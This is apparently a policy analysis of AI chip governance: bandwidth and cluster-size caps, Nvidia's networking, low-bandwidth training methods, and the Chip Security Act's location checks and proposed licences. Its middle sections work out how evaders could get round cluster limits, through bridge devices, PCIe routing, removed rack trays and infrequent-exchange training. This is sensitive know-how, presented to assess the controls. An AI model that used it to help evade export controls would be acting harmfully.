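A milder bandwidth limit has already failed to prevent large training runs. The October 2022 export rules covered powerful chips that could transfer at least 600 GB/s, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400 GB/s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the 2023 rules dropped the bandwidth test and restricted chips mainly by processing performance.

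Experience with the H800 shows that engineers can work around a moderate limit on link speed. But the H800's links were still 400 times as fast as the 1 GB/s limit in the 2023 proposal, so this is weak evidence about whether engineers could work around a limit that strict.

Some policy researchers still favour the idea for exports. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes wider controls on chips that lack a security certificate, and lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the ways to earn one. A foreign buyer might accept a limited chip if the alternative were no chip at all, but an American developer would have no such reason to agree because it can already buy unlimited chips.

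### Racks as units of control

Racks would be easier for inspectors to track than chips. A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 Blackwells, which fit in about 400 NVL72 racks. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling and a large power supply, so an owner could hardly move one unnoticed. Technicians from Nvidia's partners also install and repair many of the racks, which gives Nvidia regular chances to check what is there.

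However, a smuggler could remove individual trays from a rack. An NVL72 has 18 trays with four GPUs each. Attestation of the whole rack could reveal a missing tray, because the remaining trays would report a smaller group, but only if the rack was already running and connected to a monitoring service.

Racks also have room for monitoring equipment. Petrie and Aarne note that each NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and that a monitoring processor could go in one of them. They also suggest replacing the network card with a version that can inspect and block the data passing through it. An outside company might be able to build such a card without much help from Nvidia.

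Adding a card would avoid the years of delay that come with redesigning the chip. But an owner can more easily separate a card from the accelerator, so both would need to be in a single tamper-resistant enclosure.

The choice of where to put a limit is difficult because no single component is both well informed and secure.

| Place | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | The whole cluster | The operator can alter it, and tools differ between vendors |
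| Accelerator | Its own connections | It may not know the cluster's full layout |
| Network card | Traffic in and out of a server | It sees only the devices connected to it |
| Switch | Devices plugged into it | The owner can buy another maker's switch |

Controls on groups of chips are also vulnerable to an attacker who compromises only a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these devices can act as bridges between groups that are supposed to be separate. Each group first averages its own results, so only one device per group has to pass them on. With 73,000 H100s in sets of 256, an attacker would need about 285 bridges, or 0.4% of the chips. If every chip had its own meter, the attacker would have to tamper with nearly all the chips.

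O'Gara and colleagues describe a second workaround, in which data leaves an accelerator through the ordinary PCIe connection and the server's main processor instead of NVLink. Training this way would be slower than normal, but a limit on NVLink alone would not prevent it.

A government can also record the size of clusters without special hardware. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules to carry out the 2023 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report them. Ansari gives the order's thresholds as 10²⁰ operations per second and a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s reach the computing threshold at their rated 8-bit speed. The proposed rules lost their legal basis when the order was revoked in January 2025.

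A reporting duty of this kind would cover TPUs and Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, but it depends on owners reporting honestly. Signed records from Nvidia's racks could help a government check the reports, at least for clusters that use Nvidia's chips.

### Which clusters use Nvidia's networks

A limit built only into Nvidia's scale-out switches would not affect much of frontier AI training. The table shows what several leading operators have disclosed about clusters they built since 2023, though newer clusters may differ.

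| Operator | Accelerators | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (Colossus) | Nvidia | Nvidia's Spectrum-X |
| Microsoft (H100 clusters) | Nvidia | Nvidia's InfiniBand |
| Meta (first 2024 cluster) | Nvidia | Nvidia's InfiniBand |
| Meta (second 2024 cluster) | Nvidia | Ethernet with Arista switches |
| Amazon | Nvidia and Trainium | Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) |
| Google (TPU clusters) | TPU | Google's own network |

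Meta's two clusters, each with 24,576 H100s, offer the best comparison. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on the cluster with Arista's Ethernet switches, and said that neither cluster's network held back its large jobs. A developer can therefore avoid Nvidia's switches while keeping its Nvidia GPUs and nearly all its software, which is much easier than moving to another vendor's accelerators. Meta has since announced that it will also use Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches, which suggests that it chooses networks, like chips, on price and performance.

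Amazon's network matters even more, because Amazon rents out so many Nvidia GPUs. In *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Haranas (2026) quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying that Amazon has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more over the next two years. The first claim is doubtful, since Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put Microsoft well ahead. But 2 million Blackwells would provide 5 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Google's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Amazon promotes EFA as a reason to run Nvidia GPUs in its cloud.

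Amazon connects Trainium chips with its own links, NeuronLink within an UltraServer and EFA between UltraServers. A Trainium3 UltraServer holds 144 chips. Amazon's new Nitro v7 network cards carry up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. That maximum is twice the speed of a Quantum-X800 port.

Google's TPUs depend on Nvidia even less. Each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and optical switches can rearrange the grid or route around a failed part. A full Ironwood pod connects 9,216 chips this way, 128 times as many as an NVL72 rack holds. Google then connects the pods through its ordinary data-centre network. Google would have to redesign its system to comply with a limit of 256 chips, and Nvidia has no way to impose that limit.

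Other companies are developing shared standards to avoid depending on Nvidia's links. UALink is a scale-up standard from a consortium that includes AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its first version, released in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. Ultra Ethernet, which followed in June 2025, adapts Ethernet for the scale-out networks of AI clusters, and any company can make equipment for it. AMD's Helios racks carry UALink traffic over Ethernet.

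Open standards could help governance in one respect, because a common method of identifying chips would work across vendors. But the standards bodies would have to agree on it first, and several of their members are the developers that a cap would restrict.

### Could NVLink Fusion extend Nvidia's reach?

Nvidia has begun to let other companies' chips use its links, which could give it some influence over chips it does not design. Through its NVLink Fusion programme, Nvidia sells a block of circuitry that lets another chip communicate over NVLink, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* explains. Customers can also use Nvidia's rack design, network cards and Spectrum-X switches.

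NVLink Fusion has many partners, but few of them make accelerators. TrendForce names Intel, Fujitsu and Qualcomm as partners for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Arm has added NVLink Fusion to its Neoverse CPU designs. These products make it easier to build systems around Nvidia's GPUs. Most of the other partners, such as Marvell, MediaTek and Synopsys, help customers design or connect custom chips.

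Two adopters have announced accelerators that will use NVLink. One is d-Matrix, whose Raptor chips are for inference. According to Nvidia's announcement, d-Matrix also plans to use Nvidia's racks, CPUs, network cards and Ethernet, so Nvidia would supply nearly everything except the accelerator. The announcement does not mention governance features or a limit on cluster size.

Amazon is the only NVLink Fusion adopter so far whose chips matter for frontier training. Nvidia says Amazon's chip-design unit will support the technology starting with Trainium4. Hardwareluxx reports that Amazon expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to start running in the second half of 2027. Anthropic has a ten-year Trainium contract, so a large share of its future computing power could end up connected by Nvidia's links.

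In principle, Nvidia could then license NVLink Fusion on the condition that Trainium4 chips identify themselves to its NVLink switches, which would let it count them. It has imposed a similar condition on foreign neoclouds by requiring Fleet Intelligence. But Amazon has far more bargaining power than a neocloud, and it has alternatives. Nvidia tells adopters that they can use "as little or much of the platform as they want". Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports, second-hand, that Amazon will use both UALink and NVLink Fusion for Trainium4. If Nvidia's conditions became a burden, Amazon could move more of its racks to UALink in a later generation.

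Even if Amazon fully adopted NVLink, Nvidia could not cap the size of a Trainium cluster. NVLink connects the chips within a rack or a small group of racks, and Amazon could keep connecting those groups through its own network, EFA. Nvidia would know how many chips were in each group, but not how many groups were training the same model. The Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips already in use would also stay outside the scheme.

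### Training over slow connections

A bandwidth limit works only if training needs bandwidth, as ordinary pre-training does. The US proposal uses sets of 256 accelerators. If a set of H100s that size trained a trillion-parameter model at 40% utilisation, it could process about 34,000 tokens a second, so a step on a million tokens would take about 30 seconds.

The set would then have to share its results with the others before the next step. The usual way of averaging the 2 terabytes of updates requires each set to send about 4 terabytes. At 1 GB/s, this would take 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour, for every 30 seconds of useful work. The delay would make the run take about 134 times as long, so the limit would effectively prevent it.

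Developers can avoid most of that delay by exchanging results less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, each group trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. If the same sets averaged their changes every 500 steps, they would compute for 15,000 seconds and then spend 4,000 seconds exchanging data, so they would be idle 21% of the time.

| Method | Computing between exchanges | Exchange at 1 GB/s | Time idle |
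|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 30 seconds | 4,000 seconds | 99% |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 15,000 seconds | 4,000 seconds | 21% |
| Every 500 steps, updates compressed to 4 bits | 15,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 6% |

Google researchers have also shown that groups can keep training while they exchange data, which would further reduce idle time. On these figures, a limit of 1 GB/s would slow training somewhat but not prevent it, if the method works for a model this large.

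Published evidence does not yet show frontier-scale training across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One of them, Prime Intellect, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens in 2024. The run used up to 14 servers at a time on three continents, and the chips spent 83% to 96% of their time computing. It took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

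In March 2026, a group of developers published Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training used nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a thousandth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

The loss of model quality is harder to measure than idle time. When groups train separately for longer, their versions of the model drift apart, and averaging them can produce a slightly worse model. Google researchers reported in 2025 that this loss shrank as models grew, which would help anyone trying to avoid a limit. But they tested at most eight groups and models of up to 10 billion parameters. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 285 groups of 256 H100s, and drift could be much worse with so many groups.

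The size of each group may therefore matter more than the speed of its outside connection. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes. A group of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes, just enough to hold the model. A group of 64 has only 5 terabytes, so the model would have to be split between groups, which would exchange data at every step. Newer chips have more memory, so regulators would have to keep reducing the number of chips permitted per group to maintain the same limit.

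Frontier developers may train across several sites anyway, because one site cannot always get enough electricity. Any improvement that helps them do this would also help an evader spread a run across groups of limited chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licensing or location checks. Those features act on each chip separately, regardless of how the chips communicate.

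## Would other chip makers follow if Nvidia went first?

If only Nvidia's chips carried governance features, its rivals could copy the features, wait for a law to require them, or try to win customers by selling chips without them. The best test so far is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden countries. It covers AMD's, Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, but it had not become law as of 4 December 2026. There is little sign that rivals would add such features without it.

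### Why Nvidia's example might spread

Trade associations want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*. The center, a nonprofit that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can validate the checks at that scale without first deploying them. Nvidia could make that validation possible by deploying the checks before other chip makers do.

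Small trials miss rare errors. Suppose a check wrongly flags one GPU in 10,000 each day. A trial on 100 GPUs would produce about one false alarm every 100 days, so engineers might think the check worked perfectly. On a million GPUs it would produce about 100 a day, probably more than US export officials could investigate. The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already monitors would produce about ten a day, enough to find and fix the causes before other vendors adopted the check.

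Nvidia's adoption could also make location checks cheaper for the next vendor. Trusted servers can time the reply of any chip that can sign a message, so AMD could use the same servers as Nvidia. AMD would then pay for little more than its own firmware update, which costs far less than the servers.

If Nvidia went first, regulators would have a working example. Under recent drafts of the bill, the Commerce Department could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. If Nvidia was already running location checks by then, its rivals would struggle to argue that the checks were infeasible.

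Nvidia might support extending a governance requirement to its competitors. It would presumably prefer no rule at all, but if its chips have to carry a feature, it is better off when AMD's chips carry it too, because customers then can't avoid the feature by switching.

### Why it might not

AMD has little reason to add the feature voluntarily, because it does best when only Nvidia's chips carry it. AMD's advantage would be small if the feature were a location check, which would burden customers little, and much larger if it were a licence that could stop a chip from working.

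Nvidia could also respond to a disadvantage by trying to remove its own obligation instead of extending it to others. It could easily withdraw the Fleet Intelligence requirement, which it imposed on its customers itself. Lawmakers might decide that a voluntary scheme covering most smuggled chips was good enough and turn to other problems.

Several future events would help show which argument is right.

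| What to watch | Nvidia's example is spreading | Nvidia's example has stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lobbying | It supports equal rules for all vendors | It tries to remove the rules |
| AMD's products | AMD offers location checks before a law requires them | AMD waits for a law |
| Congress | It passes a law covering every vendor | It relies on Nvidia's voluntary scheme |
| Later regulation | Commerce uses Nvidia's results to set stricter standards | Commerce keeps the first standard |

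The early evidence is mixed. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that in September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were both lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill. That counts against the idea that Nvidia would push for equal rules, though the lobbying took place two months before Nvidia announced its own requirement.

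Congress is still interested, however. On 3 December, three days after Nvidia's announcement, Senator Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

His support may owe more to a scandal at Nvidia than to the company's scheme. Lau and colleagues write that Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia added momentum to the push for chip legislation.

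### The Chip Security Act's progress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Act on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later, with sponsors split evenly between the two parties. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Super Micro indictments a week earlier were the decisive trigger.

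Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in mid-July that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July.

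By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording, and the administration had commented on some of the measures without endorsing them.

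Support from congressional leaders does not guarantee that the Act will survive. A year earlier, Congress dropped another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the final defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This time Republican leaders have a reason to settle the terms quickly, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

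Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate at The Alliance for Secure AI, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He did not give separate odds for the Chip Security Act.

### Who would have to comply

The Act identifies chips by their export classification, not by who makes them. The main classification, 3A090, depends largely on a performance score, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold that the US government set in 2023 is 4,800 points. At 8 bits, the scores are

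- Google Ironwood: 4,600 × 8 ≈ 37,000
- AMD MI355X: 5,000 × 8 ≈ 40,000
- Amazon Trainium2: 1,300 × 8 ≈ 10,000.

All three are well above the threshold, so the Act would cover them along with Nvidia's leading chips. This is a normal way to write export rules. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same classifications, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

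The most detailed recent text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. The Senate's wording may differ. Huizenga's version would apply to companies that design chips, but not to manufacturers such as TSMC that only make them. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, so Commerce could not use it to have limits on cluster size built into switches.

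The amendment also exempts every chip in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Even if all vendors complied, the Act would not monitor the chips that American developers use at home, where most frontier training probably takes place.

### Which methods would count

The June amendment gives Commerce four kinds of method to choose from:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
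- regular statements from a US company, or another organisation Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for
- timing checks by a trusted server
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. A law that covers every vendor could therefore still treat them unequally.

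The requirements have weakened since 2025. The next table compares the amendment with the original Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) and with the committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
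| Location check on each chip | Required | One option | One option |
| Rule on reporting problems | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger features due | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger features appropriate | Must require them | May require them | May require them |

Rehman, a blogger who stresses that she has no legal background, makes two useful criticisms of the committee version. The first is that regular audits are weaker than surprise ones, because an operator with time to prepare can hide evidence. The second is that the successive deadlines allow a long delay. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, the study of stronger features could take until December 2028, and Commerce could take two more years to require them.

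The original study would have considered ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how a smuggled chip worked. The June amendment names neither, though it lets Commerce study other methods. Under the amendment, the Act also cannot be read as an instruction to require location checks that need new hardware, or kill switches. In this case, lawmakers found it easier to cover every vendor than to keep the requirements strong.

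The amendment also addresses the fear that buyers will turn to foreign chips. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security. There would also have to be a large enough supply of uncovered foreign chips that other export control powers had not dealt with. Commerce would have to give Congress its figures 30 days before issuing a waiver. Huawei's growth could eventually give chip makers grounds to ask for one.

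### What chip makers have said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could comply. According to Infobae's account of his remarks, Nvidia's representatives readily agreed in technical discussions that it could, but never said so in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

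The two positions may be compatible. Nvidia could be confident that it can build a timing check, while the association doubts that companies can run one reliably on every exported chip. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", which doesn't settle whether they would work at scale. Nvidia's decision to require location reports from foreign neoclouds weakens the association's objection, but Nvidia has not yet published results that would answer it.

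Cost seems to be a weaker objection to timing checks. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, compared the bill's options and found timing checks the cheapest, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article. That is plausible because auditors have to visit each site repeatedly, while one server can check many sites remotely. The finding suggests that Commerce would not need to choose audits to save money.

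AMD's known position comes from a Politico report that it lobbied alongside Nvidia, arguing that broad restrictions could speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. AMD would gain from a rule that applied only to Nvidia, so it makes sense that it would oppose a bill that applied to both. But the two companies lobbied against several chip measures at once, and AMD may object less to location checks than to limits on its sales.

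Google and Amazon do not appear to have taken public positions on the Act. They have less to fear from it than AMD does, because they keep most of their chips in their own data centres.

### How ready the other vendors are

Google is probably closest to having its own location checks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips and other chips in its data centres for security reasons. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Tracking chips in its own buildings is easier than proving their location to a government, since Google does not have to guard against its own staff falsifying the records.

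All three companies also use attestation, but mostly to protect customers' data. AMD's server processors can sign a report on the state of a customer's virtual machine, a software-defined share of a server. Amazon's Nitro system gives its cloud customers similar proof. Google uses attestation in a service that processes private data on TPUs. None of these is a public scheme for locating AI accelerators, and a signature from a server's main processor does not prove that a particular accelerator is present.

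The timing check has modest technical requirements. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposes running it from a trusted device inside the data centre. A GPU that replied within 10 microseconds would be less than a mile away. At that speed, the device could check 100,000 GPUs in about a second. Foster suggests that a locked-down iPhone, which can find its position by satellite, might serve as the device.

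Fast signing would be the difficult part. If a chip took a full millisecond to sign its reply, the device could show only that the chip was within about 150 km of it. That would still be enough to identify the country in most places.

Google and Amazon might not have to build even this. Under the June amendment, a US company can account for its chips in regular statements if Commerce finds that the company keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. That describes the two companies' own data centres abroad, so Congress could bind every vendor without any TPU or Trainium chip gaining a governance feature. AMD, like Nvidia, sells most of its chips to other companies, so it would depend more on audits, timing checks or its customers' statements.

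### From location checks to licences

If the Act passes, it would help officials find diverted chips but not stop them from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the chip would have to verify before connecting. In a 2025 talk, he explained that a chip could check that its licence was still valid each time it starts, using a clock its owner could not alter. The owner might renew the licence every six months.

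A six-month licence would not necessarily stop a training run, because a developer could renew it just before starting a 100-day run and finish long before it expired. To halt a run, a regulator would need much shorter licences and chips that checked them while running as well as at start-up.

Foster also wants to prevent any single government from controlling the licences. In his example, six countries each hold part of the key that signs them, and any four can issue one together. A standard method for splitting the key gives each country one point on a secret cubic curve, whose height at zero is the key. Four points determine the curve, but three reveal nothing about the key. Any three countries could therefore block a licence by refusing to take part.

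Moving from location checks to licences would be a larger step than extending location checks from Nvidia to every vendor. AMD could add a location check using a key and software much like Nvidia's. Licences would require more from every vendor, including Nvidia, because each chip would need a trustworthy clock, a start-up process that owners could not bypass, and protection against reinstalling older, less secure firmware. Foster found references in Nvidia's public documents to a debugging mode that seemed to bypass secure start-up, and said exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

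Licensing errors would also be far more disruptive than location-check errors, because a licensing fault stops the chip, while a false alarm from a location check leads to an inquiry and the chip keeps working. If one chip in 10,000 failed its licence check each day, a run on 100,000 chips would lose ten chips a day, and each loss could interrupt training until a spare took over.

The June amendment could not support such a scheme because it exempts chips in the United States and does not authorise kill switches. Congress would have to change both to limit American frontier developers.

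It would also need a different political coalition. Foster said that he and Cotton agreed on "approximately nothing" apart from this issue, and that persuading colleagues to support detecting smuggling had been easy. But he wants licensing to do more than stop smuggling. He gave the example of Elon Musk refusing to report what his chips were doing, which the government could raise when Musk's licence came up for renewal. Many of the lawmakers who voted to track chips bound for China may not want the government to have that power over an American company.
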